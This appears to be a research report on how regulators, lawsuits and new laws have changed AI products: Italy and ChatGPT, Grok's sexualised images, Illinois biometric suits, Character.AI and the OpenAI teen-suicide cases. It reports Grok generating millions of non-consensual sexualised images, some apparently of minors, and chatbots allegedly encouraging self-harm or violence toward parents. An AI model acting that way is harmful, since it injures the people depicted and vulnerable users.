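A deeper criticism is that the orders dealt with paperwork. OpenAI could meet the demand about its legal basis by changing a few sentences in a policy, without removing anything from the model. None of the nine demands concerned what ChatGPT might say to someone who was suicidal or delusional. The right to object also helps only people who know about it and use it.

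The Garante replied that it didn't want to hamper AI, according to Fortune (2023). Within two weeks it had offered OpenAI a way to end the suspension, which it lifted as soon as the company met the first seven demands. It also had to work within a law about personal data, which gives it no general power to judge whether a chatbot is safe. The notices mattered too, because people can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about. But this defence works better for privacy than for child safety, because a declared age and a stern notice protect very few children.

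### When a suspension works

The threat of losing a market has influenced other companies too. Christakis describes how Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta started the training nearly a year later, with clearer notices, easier ways to object and filters on what the model could reveal. In August 2024, the same regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently and was not fined.

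Italy also banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's service, but the company didn't engage with the GDPR's requirements, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. The regulator stopped the service in Italy without getting the company to change it. DeepSeek's models are open, so Italians can still use them through other providers.

OpenAI had more reason to fear that regulators in larger countries would copy Italy than to worry about its Italian sales. If its own comparison with the fine is right, it had earned less than €1 million in Italy in the period concerned, so it probably wasn't protecting those sales. Cooperating was a fairly easy way to keep larger countries from following Italy. A small country's regulator therefore has much more influence when its neighbours enforce the same law and the company wants to sell to all of them.

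The Garante also made cooperation easy. It could check compliance with most of its first seven demands by opening the website, and OpenAI could meet them without retraining a model. A demand that ChatGPT never harm a child would have addressed a worse danger, but neither side could have shown by 30 April that OpenAI had met it. Age verification falls in between, since a regulator can test it by posing as a child. The Garante did test Replika's age checks, but it published its verdict two years after the suspension, when Luka no longer needed to pass the test to reopen.

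## What made xAI restrict Grok's sexualised images of real people?

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted its chatbot Grok little more than two weeks after a scandal began over its sexualised images of real people, whereas Italy's privacy regulator took four weeks to bring about changes to ChatGPT. No regulator in Britain, the EU or the United States had yet ordered xAI to change Grok. Several outside groups were counting Grok's images at the time, so the effect of outside pressure is easier to measure for Grok than for almost any other AI product in use.

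### How the images spread

People can use Grok in its app, on its website and through an account on X, the social network that xAI then owned. A user on X can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the account posts the result publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, reports that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to the website in August 2025. In late December, Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the network with one click.

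Many users had the tool undress women. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. AI Forensics collected posts mentioning Grok and found that about 95 per cent were replies to other people, so a woman could find the altered picture directly under her own photograph.

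xAI had hardly anyone inside to object, since its safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. xAI also gave Grok permissive instructions. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes a Virginia state lawsuit which alleges that the instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.

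### Counting the images

The best-known figure, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Musk sued the center, a campaign group, in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case.

The center drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. Software classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, photorealistic pictures of people. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that is about 3 million, or about 190 a minute over the eleven days. After a manual check, the researchers also counted 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

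The sample is so large that the estimate of 3 million could be off by only about 1 per cent through chance alone. The estimate for children is based on just 101 images and could be off by a fifth in either direction.

The definition matters much more. The center counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It did not look at users' prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many people had agreed to the picture or had already been wearing a bikini. Three million is probably too high as a count of images made without consent. But AI Forensics points out that definitions based on sexual content also miss some abuse, such as removing a Muslim woman's hijab.

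Conger and colleagues at the New York Times made a separate, more conservative estimate. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexualised pictures of women.

Neither of these counts covers the period after the restrictions, but AI Forensics measured images from before and after. In its sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent.

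X had made two changes by then. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying users. Verified users, who had made 22 per cent of the images before that date, made almost all of them afterwards. If they kept making images at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, the total fell by 78 per cent. But having fewer users doesn't change what the remaining ones ask for, so the payment rule doesn't explain well why the *share* of images showing minimal attire fell. AI Forensics inferred that X had also added safeguards.

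On those assumptions, for every 100 images X had before, it would have had about 22 afterwards, and the number showing minimal attire would have fallen from 53 to at most about two. The real reduction was almost certainly large, but it may have been smaller or larger than this estimate, because the first sample mostly predates the peak and some people probably subscribed to keep using the tool.

### Which pressure came first?

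The dates rule out some of the possible causes.

| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | What happened on X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation | |
| 3 January | | Musk warns users who make illegal content of consequences |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X; researchers publish the first large analysis | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
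| 9 January | | X limits image tools to paying users |
| By 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 13–14 January | | Minimal attire falls below 10 per cent of images |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X announces limits for all users |
| 16 January | California demands that xAI stop | |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |

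Accounts differ by a day on both of X's restrictions, probably because of time zones.

Rankin describes the restriction to paying users as a response to the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and to other countries' investigations. If AI Forensics has the dates right, the bans came after the restriction and can't have caused it, though X may have expected them. By 9 January X faced a French investigation, questions from Ofcom, the Commission's order and press coverage around the world. These pressures came within a week of one another, so the dates don't show which mattered most.

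The limit also cost X little. Virginia's lawsuit argues that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". *Grok’d*, a rapid analysis by CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, identifies one benefit of the limit: subscribers have usually given billing details, so the company or the police can trace them more easily.

The safeguards followed more closely after the threat of being blocked in whole countries. Sexualised images were still very common in the first week of January, but their share had fallen sharply by the 13th or 14th. In between, two governments blocked Grok and Ofcom opened its investigation. AI Forensics gives no figures for those days, so X may have started filtering before the blocks. California's investigation and the Commission's formal case both came too late to explain the fall, although the Commission had already signalled a possible case by ordering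 X to keep documents.

X's announcement of 14 January is further evidence that law mattered. X said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that X would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. X would have had little reason to tie a restriction to national law if it had been concerned only about bad publicity. *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Musk at first defended users' right to make whatever the law allowed, and that xAI changed the software under threat of regional bans.

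The company, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, gives a different explanation. It told Rankin that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests had been enough. CIR found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, which would have been easy to block from the start.

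Advertisers probably had little to do with the restrictions. Neither AI Forensics nor Conger and colleagues mention any who left X over the images. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that engagement had just reached its highest level in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, but traffic like that would have given X a commercial reason not to restrict the feature.

The effects of press coverage and legal threats are harder to separate, since Ofcom says it acted on reports of what Grok was doing. Journalists and researchers probably prompted regulators to act, and the risk of further bans then led X to switch from charging for the images to filtering them.

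### The same images on Grok's own site

The grade of *changed* applies only to Grok on X. A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to let users make sexual content in private.

The website had always been the more explicit service. AI Forensics analysed two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people shown were political figures, and others appeared to be minors. CIR found after 9 January that anyone could use the site without logging in, paying or proving their age. When a CIR employee uploaded a childhood photograph of themselves, Grok edited it to show the child in a bikini.

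This is displacement within one company. X limited the product that regulators were investigating, while xAI left a more explicit website open. The same owner controlled both products, but regulation and press attention could each explain why they were treated differently. British regulators had far less power over the website, and its images were private, so they attracted less attention from the press.

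Nobody outside the company knows how many users moved to the app or the website. The total harm probably still fell, because the public posts were themselves harassment. They appeared under the victim's own pictures, where friends, colleagues and strangers could see them. Making the images harder to create also deters people who would never have looked for a specialist site. The largest forum for sexual deepfakes hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues, while Grok was posting some 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Videos and still images aren't directly comparable, but the difference in scale is very large.

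The problem persisted into the autumn. In June, Wired reported that people could still make fake nudes with Grok. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found users making child sexual abuse material with Grok.

### What British law left out

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February why it could not pursue the website in the same way as X. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the act if it interacts only with the individual user, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot produce pornography.

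Grok's website can produce pornography, so Ofcom could consider whether xAI was checking users' ages properly, but the regulator could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The act's rules on illegal content applied if Grok undressed a woman in a reply on X, because other users could see the picture, but generally not if it made the same picture for one person on the website.

Privacy law covered some of what the Online Safety Act left out, much as it had in Italy. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI. The investigation covers whether they processed personal data lawfully and built safeguards against harmful manipulated images, and it isn't limited to pictures that users share.

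A new criminal offence closed part of the gap three days later. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal in Britain, and from 6 February it was also illegal to create one or ask for one to be made. The offence applies even to someone who uses only Grok's website. Police can also use older laws on child abuse material. Masnick and Bode (2026), writing for Techdirt, report that people have been arrested for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them.

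Prosecuting users has limits when they live all over the world. CIR tried to locate the 20 people who had asked Grok for the most images in a one-hour sample from 7 January, and placed only one in Britain. The company is a more practical target, but Ofcom said that changing its own powers was up to the government and Parliament. In its October update on the case, Ofcom still dealt only with X and mentioned no new power over standalone chatbots.

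### Investigations still without findings

Ofcom opened its case a week after first contacting X. Almost eleven months later, it has not published even a provisional finding. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it also planned an audit for February and March in which its staff would test X and Grok from accounts Ofcom controlled.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) announced on 14 October that the case would now focus on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some X accounts could see pornography without proof that the user was an adult. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without ruling on whether X had broken them. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, but the episode shows that an investigation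 can lead to product changes before it ends, if the company chooses to fix a problem rather than dispute it.

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing harm, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed blocks within days, but Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

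Ofcom defends its pace by arguing that decisions need a fair process if they are to "stick". Italy's fine against OpenAI was overturned in court, which supports that argument. But a company that has already made its most visible concession has less to fear with each month that passes without a finding, and meanwhile people can still make the images elsewhere.

The European Commission's case is also unresolved, Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to identify and reduce serious risks from its service before harm occurs. None of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". So although the duty was already in force, it had no effect on the launch of the image tool.

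The case also depends on how much of Grok the act covers. AI Forensics believes that Grok's website and apps fall outside it, and that users and the company can therefore avoid the rules by moving there. Vergnolle argues that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed them all. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, it can close much of the gap without a new law. She also notes that the US government is pressing European regulators to enforce the act less strictly.

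California acted quickly, but there is no public sign so far that its investigation has led to a fine or settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) gave the company five days to report what it was doing to stop making and distributing the images. The day after that deadline, Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still allowed sexual content. California district attorneys can now also bring cases against companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of deepfakes, according to CalMatters (2026).

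Virginia and Oregon also sued Musk's companies on 23 November, accusing them of breaking consumer protection law. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. X had announced new limits in January to calm the scandal, but Virginia alleges that its statements about them were misleading, partly because the app and website could still make the images.

### New offences and bans

The United States already had a federal law on these images when the scandal began, but its main requirement for platforms had not yet taken effect. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required social networks and similar services to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission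 enforces this requirement.

Faster removal would have helped in January. The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still publicly accessible on X on the 15th. But the duty begins only once somebody has published a picture and the victim has found and reported it, so it does not stop a chatbot from making one in private. The act's definition also mainly covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures would fall outside it.

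Britain has begun to press platforms to act before a victim complains. In September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading, but these measures do not address the tool that makes the images.

The EU has gone further by banning the tools themselves. Its governments and parliament agreed in May 2026 to add the ban to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems sold for making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such material.

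For Grok, the rule on safety measures matters most because xAI sells Grok as a general assistant, not an undressing app. The rule applies wherever people use the system, so xAI can't avoid it by moving the feature from X to its own website. xAI had already signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code that covers these images, but the ban is legally binding.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act. That criticism is fair for X, which the Act plainly covers, but weaker for the website, because the Commission has not yet decided whether the Act applies there. The new ban leaves regulators to decide whether a filter is reasonable if it stops most requests but fails against a determined user.

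## When have lawsuits changed an AI product?

The EU's ban on undressing tools relies on regulators to enforce it. In the United States, people who say an AI product harmed them can often sue the company themselves. Companies have changed products long before any trial, sometimes within days of a complaint.

### How a lawsuit puts a price on harm

A company can estimate the cost of a lawsuit by multiplying its chance of losing by the damages it would owe, then adding its legal fees. Suppose a chatbot company has a 10 per cent chance of losing a $50 million case and will spend $3 million on lawyers either way. The expected cost is $8 million, so a safeguard that would prevent the case is worth buying if it costs less than that. If twenty families could bring the same case, the safeguard is worth up to $160 million.

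Lawsuits can also hurt companies in ways that are harder to measure. Before a trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents, which can damage a company well beyond the case. Warnings from Meta's safety staff about romantic chatbots came out this way in New Mexico's lawsuit. Insurers add pressure too. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. A company without cover has to pay damages itself or persuade an insurer that its product is safe.

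All of this depends on whether the injured person can sue. The law of negligence and defective products covers physical injuries, but a loss of privacy is hard to value in dollars. Legislatures sometimes solve this by creating a private right of action with a fixed sum for each violation.

A company's terms of service can weaken the right to sue by sending disputes to private arbitration. In September 2025 a mother testifying as Jane Doe told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her son had stopped eating, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm after months on the companion app Character.AI. *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports her allegation that the company then pushed her claim into arbitration, where she could get no more than $100. Character.AI denied offering her $100 or claiming such a limit.

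Chatbot companies can also argue that the law doesn't apply to their products. A company may argue that the First Amendment, which protects speech, prevents a court from punishing it for a chatbot's words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields websites from most liability for what other people post. That defense suits a social network much better than a chatbot, which composes its own answers, and Character.AI did not rely on it when it first asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a death. Strict liability for defects, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, traditionally covers goods such as cars, and companies argue that software is instead a service or a set of ideas. Plaintiffs respond by focusing on flaws in the app's design, such as missing age checks, more than on what the chatbot wrote.

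### Illinois and the cost of a face

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting their fingerprint or a scan of their face geometry. If it doesn't, the person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that the person doesn't have to show any further injury.

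Facebook users in Illinois had sued in 2015 over a feature that recognised faces in uploaded photographs and suggested whom to tag. Hardly any of them could have proved a financial loss, but the class had about 6.9 million members, so even the lower statutory sum came to $6.9 billion. Facebook offered $550 million, then raised its offer to $650 million after the judge doubted that this was enough. He gave final approval in February 2021. The settlement was less than a tenth of the minimum the statute seemed to allow.

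In November 2021 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, shut down its face recognition system worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The settlement explains only part of this decision, since it had only required Facebook to turn the feature off by default and delete class members' templates unless they agreed to keep them. Meta cited public concern and unclear rules, and was also in the middle of the scandal over Frances Haugen's leak. Still, the case had shown how much one state's law could cost. Texas, whose attorney general enforces a similar law, sued three months after the shutdown and obtained $1.4 billion in 2024.

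The grade for the tagging feature is *stopped*, but Meta kept the underlying software. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch ads that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add the technology to its smart glasses to identify people the wearer looks at. That would be more intrusive than photo tagging.

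The 2024 plans left out Illinois and Texas. Amazon said in late 2025 that a face recognition feature for its Ring doorbells would not be available in those two states or in Portland, Oregon, which has its own restrictions. Sony has never sold its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois. In each case the company and the product are the same everywhere and mainly the law differs, so these exclusions are the best evidence that the threat of liability changes products, though people in other states still got the features.

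Excluding a single state was harder for Clearview AI, which sold searches of billions of photographs it had collected from websites and probably couldn't tell reliably which faces belonged to people in Illinois. In May 2020, facing lawsuits under the Illinois act, it told a court that it was cancelling all its private customers' accounts. The ACLU sued it later that month. Their 2022 settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database, and barred sales to Illinois's state and local police until 2027.

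Clearview's product therefore changed across the country because of one state's law. The settlement did not restrict its main business, since police in other states and federal agencies could still buy searches. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford a large payment. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave class members a 23 per cent stake in the company, so they will benefit if it sells more face searches.

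Fixed damages also produced absurd results. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each unlawful scan of a person was a separate violation. An employee who used a fingerprint reader four times a day for 200 days could claim at least $800,000 for 800 violations. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature amended the act so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation, which reduced the same employee's claim to $1,000. The change brought the penalty closer to the harm, but it barely affects a product like Facebook's, where damages are high because so many people are scanned.

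### Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets people talk with characters that other users have created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with some of these characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Google had recently rehired the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

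Character.AI announced its first safety changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). Two Texas families then sued, alleging that a chatbot had told a teenager that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. That winter, the company added better filters and a separate model for teenagers, but still let them chat.

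In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that the company asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users had a right to receive information from AI. The ruling meant that the company faced demands for its documents and a trial, although it didn't establish that Character.AI had caused Sewell's death.

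On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited their chat to two hours a day and reduced the limit over the following weeks. They could still make videos and stories with characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also promised a new system for checking ages.

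### Suits, inquiry or bills?

Pressure had built up from several sources in the seven weeks before the announcement. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google, to explain how their chatbots affect children. It used its power to collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders did not require any product changes. More families sued Character.AI on 16 September. California enacted a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and Deccan Herald notes that senators introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors the day before the announcement. Reuters had also drawn national attention to the subject that August by publishing Meta's chatbot rules.

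Character.AI attributed the change to news reports and questions from regulators, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025). The company called its measures "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than its peers', according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, denied that it was responding to specific safety concerns. The company did not mention the lawsuits in this explanation, but a defendant has an obvious reason not to say that it changed a product because of injuries described in a complaint.

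The FTC's inquiry probably wasn't enough by itself, since all seven companies received the same orders and only Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers that autumn. Unlike the others, it was a small company whose main product was the subject of several lawsuits over children, one of which a judge had already allowed to proceed. Under-18s were also only about a tenth of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE, so it could give them up and keep most of its audience. The Senate bill came too late to prompt a change that must have taken weeks to prepare, though the company may have known the bill was coming. The most plausible explanation is that the lawsuits made teenage users too risky to keep, and that regulators and legislators affected when the company acted.

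### Are minors really kept out?

Character.AI's grade is *stopped*, but only for one feature and only for users the company can identify as minors. The company estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose, and it can ask for stronger proof if it suspects they are a minor. Garcia called the plan "meaningless" without more openness about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

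There is little evidence on whether the Character.AI ban works. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned as the ban was being introduced that users could easily enter a false age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, makes the same criticism, but its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal, and some of it may describe the app before November 2025. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test in which researchers posed as teenagers on the app after the ban.

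*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports such a test for younger children on other chatbots, with 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers sent messages a child might write, such as "i am in the 2nd grade", and then asked the chatbots to guess the user's age. The chatbots guessed correctly in 93 to 99 per cent of cases when the messages stated an age or school year, and in up to 42 per cent when there were only hints. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although the companies' policies bar children under 13 or require a parent's consent. Recognising a minor is therefore often easier for a company than deciding to give up the user.

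The Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a complaint that under-18s could still use Character.AI's Stories feature, so the company had not banned them from the app.

### Settlements and a bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others without disclosing the terms. No appeals court had decided whether a chatbot's output is speech or whether the app is a product. Litigation continued. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January, the first case a state had brought over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The law firm Gibbs Mura filed another suit against Character.AI and Google in August.

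Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company also described the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the filings showing that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August.

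Liability works less well when a company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and a buyer can often acquire the product without the old claims. Injured families then compete with other creditors for whatever the sale raises, unless they can recover from a richer defendant such as Google. A company close to failure also has less reason to fear a judgment it will never pay.

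The app itself will probably survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the buyer's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm whose name Character.AI had tried to keep secret.

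The original terms of the Character.AI sale would have given the buyer the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). On 24 November, 42 attorneys general announced that they opposed the sale and asked the court at least to exclude children's conversations. Eight days later, the company announced that it would not transfer any under-18 accounts or associated data. The timing suggests that the objection worked. But the sale still includes the data of children who signed up as adults, unless the company has reclassified their accounts. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

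### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faced its first suit over a teenager's suicide on 26 August 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents alleged that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI admitted the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it was working on parental controls. On 2 September it promised to release them within a month, and did so on the 29th. The controls let parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

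The FTC did not send its orders until 11 September, so its inquiry can't have prompted the parental controls. The Raines' suit is the most likely cause, although the state attorneys general had warned AI companies the day before it was filed. The cause of the next change is less clear. On 16 September, with the FTC's inquiry under way and Adam's father about to testify in the Senate, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to those who seemed to be minors. It began introducing the system widely in January 2026.

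The grade is *changed*, but parental controls help only if a parent knows about them and the child keeps using the linked account. A Washington Post columnist got around them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction is meant to prevent this, but it relies on the error-prone software that staff had cited in the dispute over adult mode. In court, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

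More families have sued since then. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's suit over her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. No court had yet tested these plaintiffs' accounts. The claims also extend beyond suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine keeping her alive.

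Tech Justice Law expected its new cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, so each family doesn't have to fight for the same documents. It also raises the stakes for OpenAI, because an early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all the cases.

### California's right to sue over companion chatbots

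California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, gives some of these plaintiffs a firmer basis for suing. It covers chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user, and exempts most customer-service bots. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly tell users that it isn't one. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service.

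Operators have extra duties to users they know are minors. At least every three hours, they must remind these users to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging minors to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

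A person injured by a violation can seek a court order and claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The sum is similar to the Illinois one, but a plaintiff must show a real injury, so a missed reminder alone is unlikely to produce a claim as large as the one against Facebook. The word "know" may also weaken the act, because a company that avoids finding out which users are minors owes fewer duties. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* found that chatbots often could identify minors but did nothing.

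No court is publicly known to have awarded damages under the act. The attorneys general have already cited laws of this kind in the Character.AI bankruptcy, arguing that the platform could not change owners without the safeguards that "companion-chatbot laws require". If the court agrees, the new owner will have to provide those safeguards even if it avoids the old lawsuits.

### Too late, too secret or too blunt?

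Liability usually comes too late for the first victim. Character.AI announced its first changes eight months after Sewell Setzer died. Defenders of liability reply that a lawsuit protects the next user, and that a clear enough threat of one can lead companies to act before anyone is hurt, as when Amazon and Sony kept products out of Illinois. But Illinois law had specified in advance what companies could not do and how much they would owe if they did it. A chatbot company has to guess how much a jury would award for a death, so it can more easily persuade itself that the risk is small.

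Settlements also keep evidence from the public. The January agreements spared Character.AI and Google a public trial, and other parents may never learn what the companies knew. The families' choice to settle is understandable, since a trial would have made them relive a child's death with no certainty of winning, and their complaints had already made many of the conversations public. State governments are better placed to demand openness. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an agreement with public changes to the product, which a private settlement need not include.

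A ban can also hurt users who benefited from the chatbots. In *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones reported teenagers' anger as the limits took effect. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. Some described companions as a comfort, or a place to explore their identity and rehearse difficult conversations. Others described dependence, withdrawal from friends and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent grief when they lost it. The posts can't show how common either experience is, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse and could not verify anyone's age.

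Even Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that Character.AI had not addressed the effect of "suddenly disabling access" on young people who had become dependent. The company could have phased out the conversations more slowly, or let teenagers keep characters that did not flirt or claim to be therapists. But it would then have had to defend either choice in the next lawsuit. Damages make a dangerous design expensive but don't specify a better one, and excluding teenagers was probably the safest option for a small company already in court.

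## Do laws written for AI change what companies release?

Unlike a court, a legislature can set a requirement before a product exists and apply it to every company at once. But most AI laws so far require companies to describe a danger but not to remove it.

### What a law can demand

AI statutes differ in how much they can do to a product before it goes on sale.

| What the law demands | Example | Can it stop a launch? |
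|---|---|---|
| No use for a named purpose | EU ban on AI that infers employees' emotions | Yes, for that purpose |
| Filing or approval before release | China's rules for public chatbots | Yes, until officials accept the filing |
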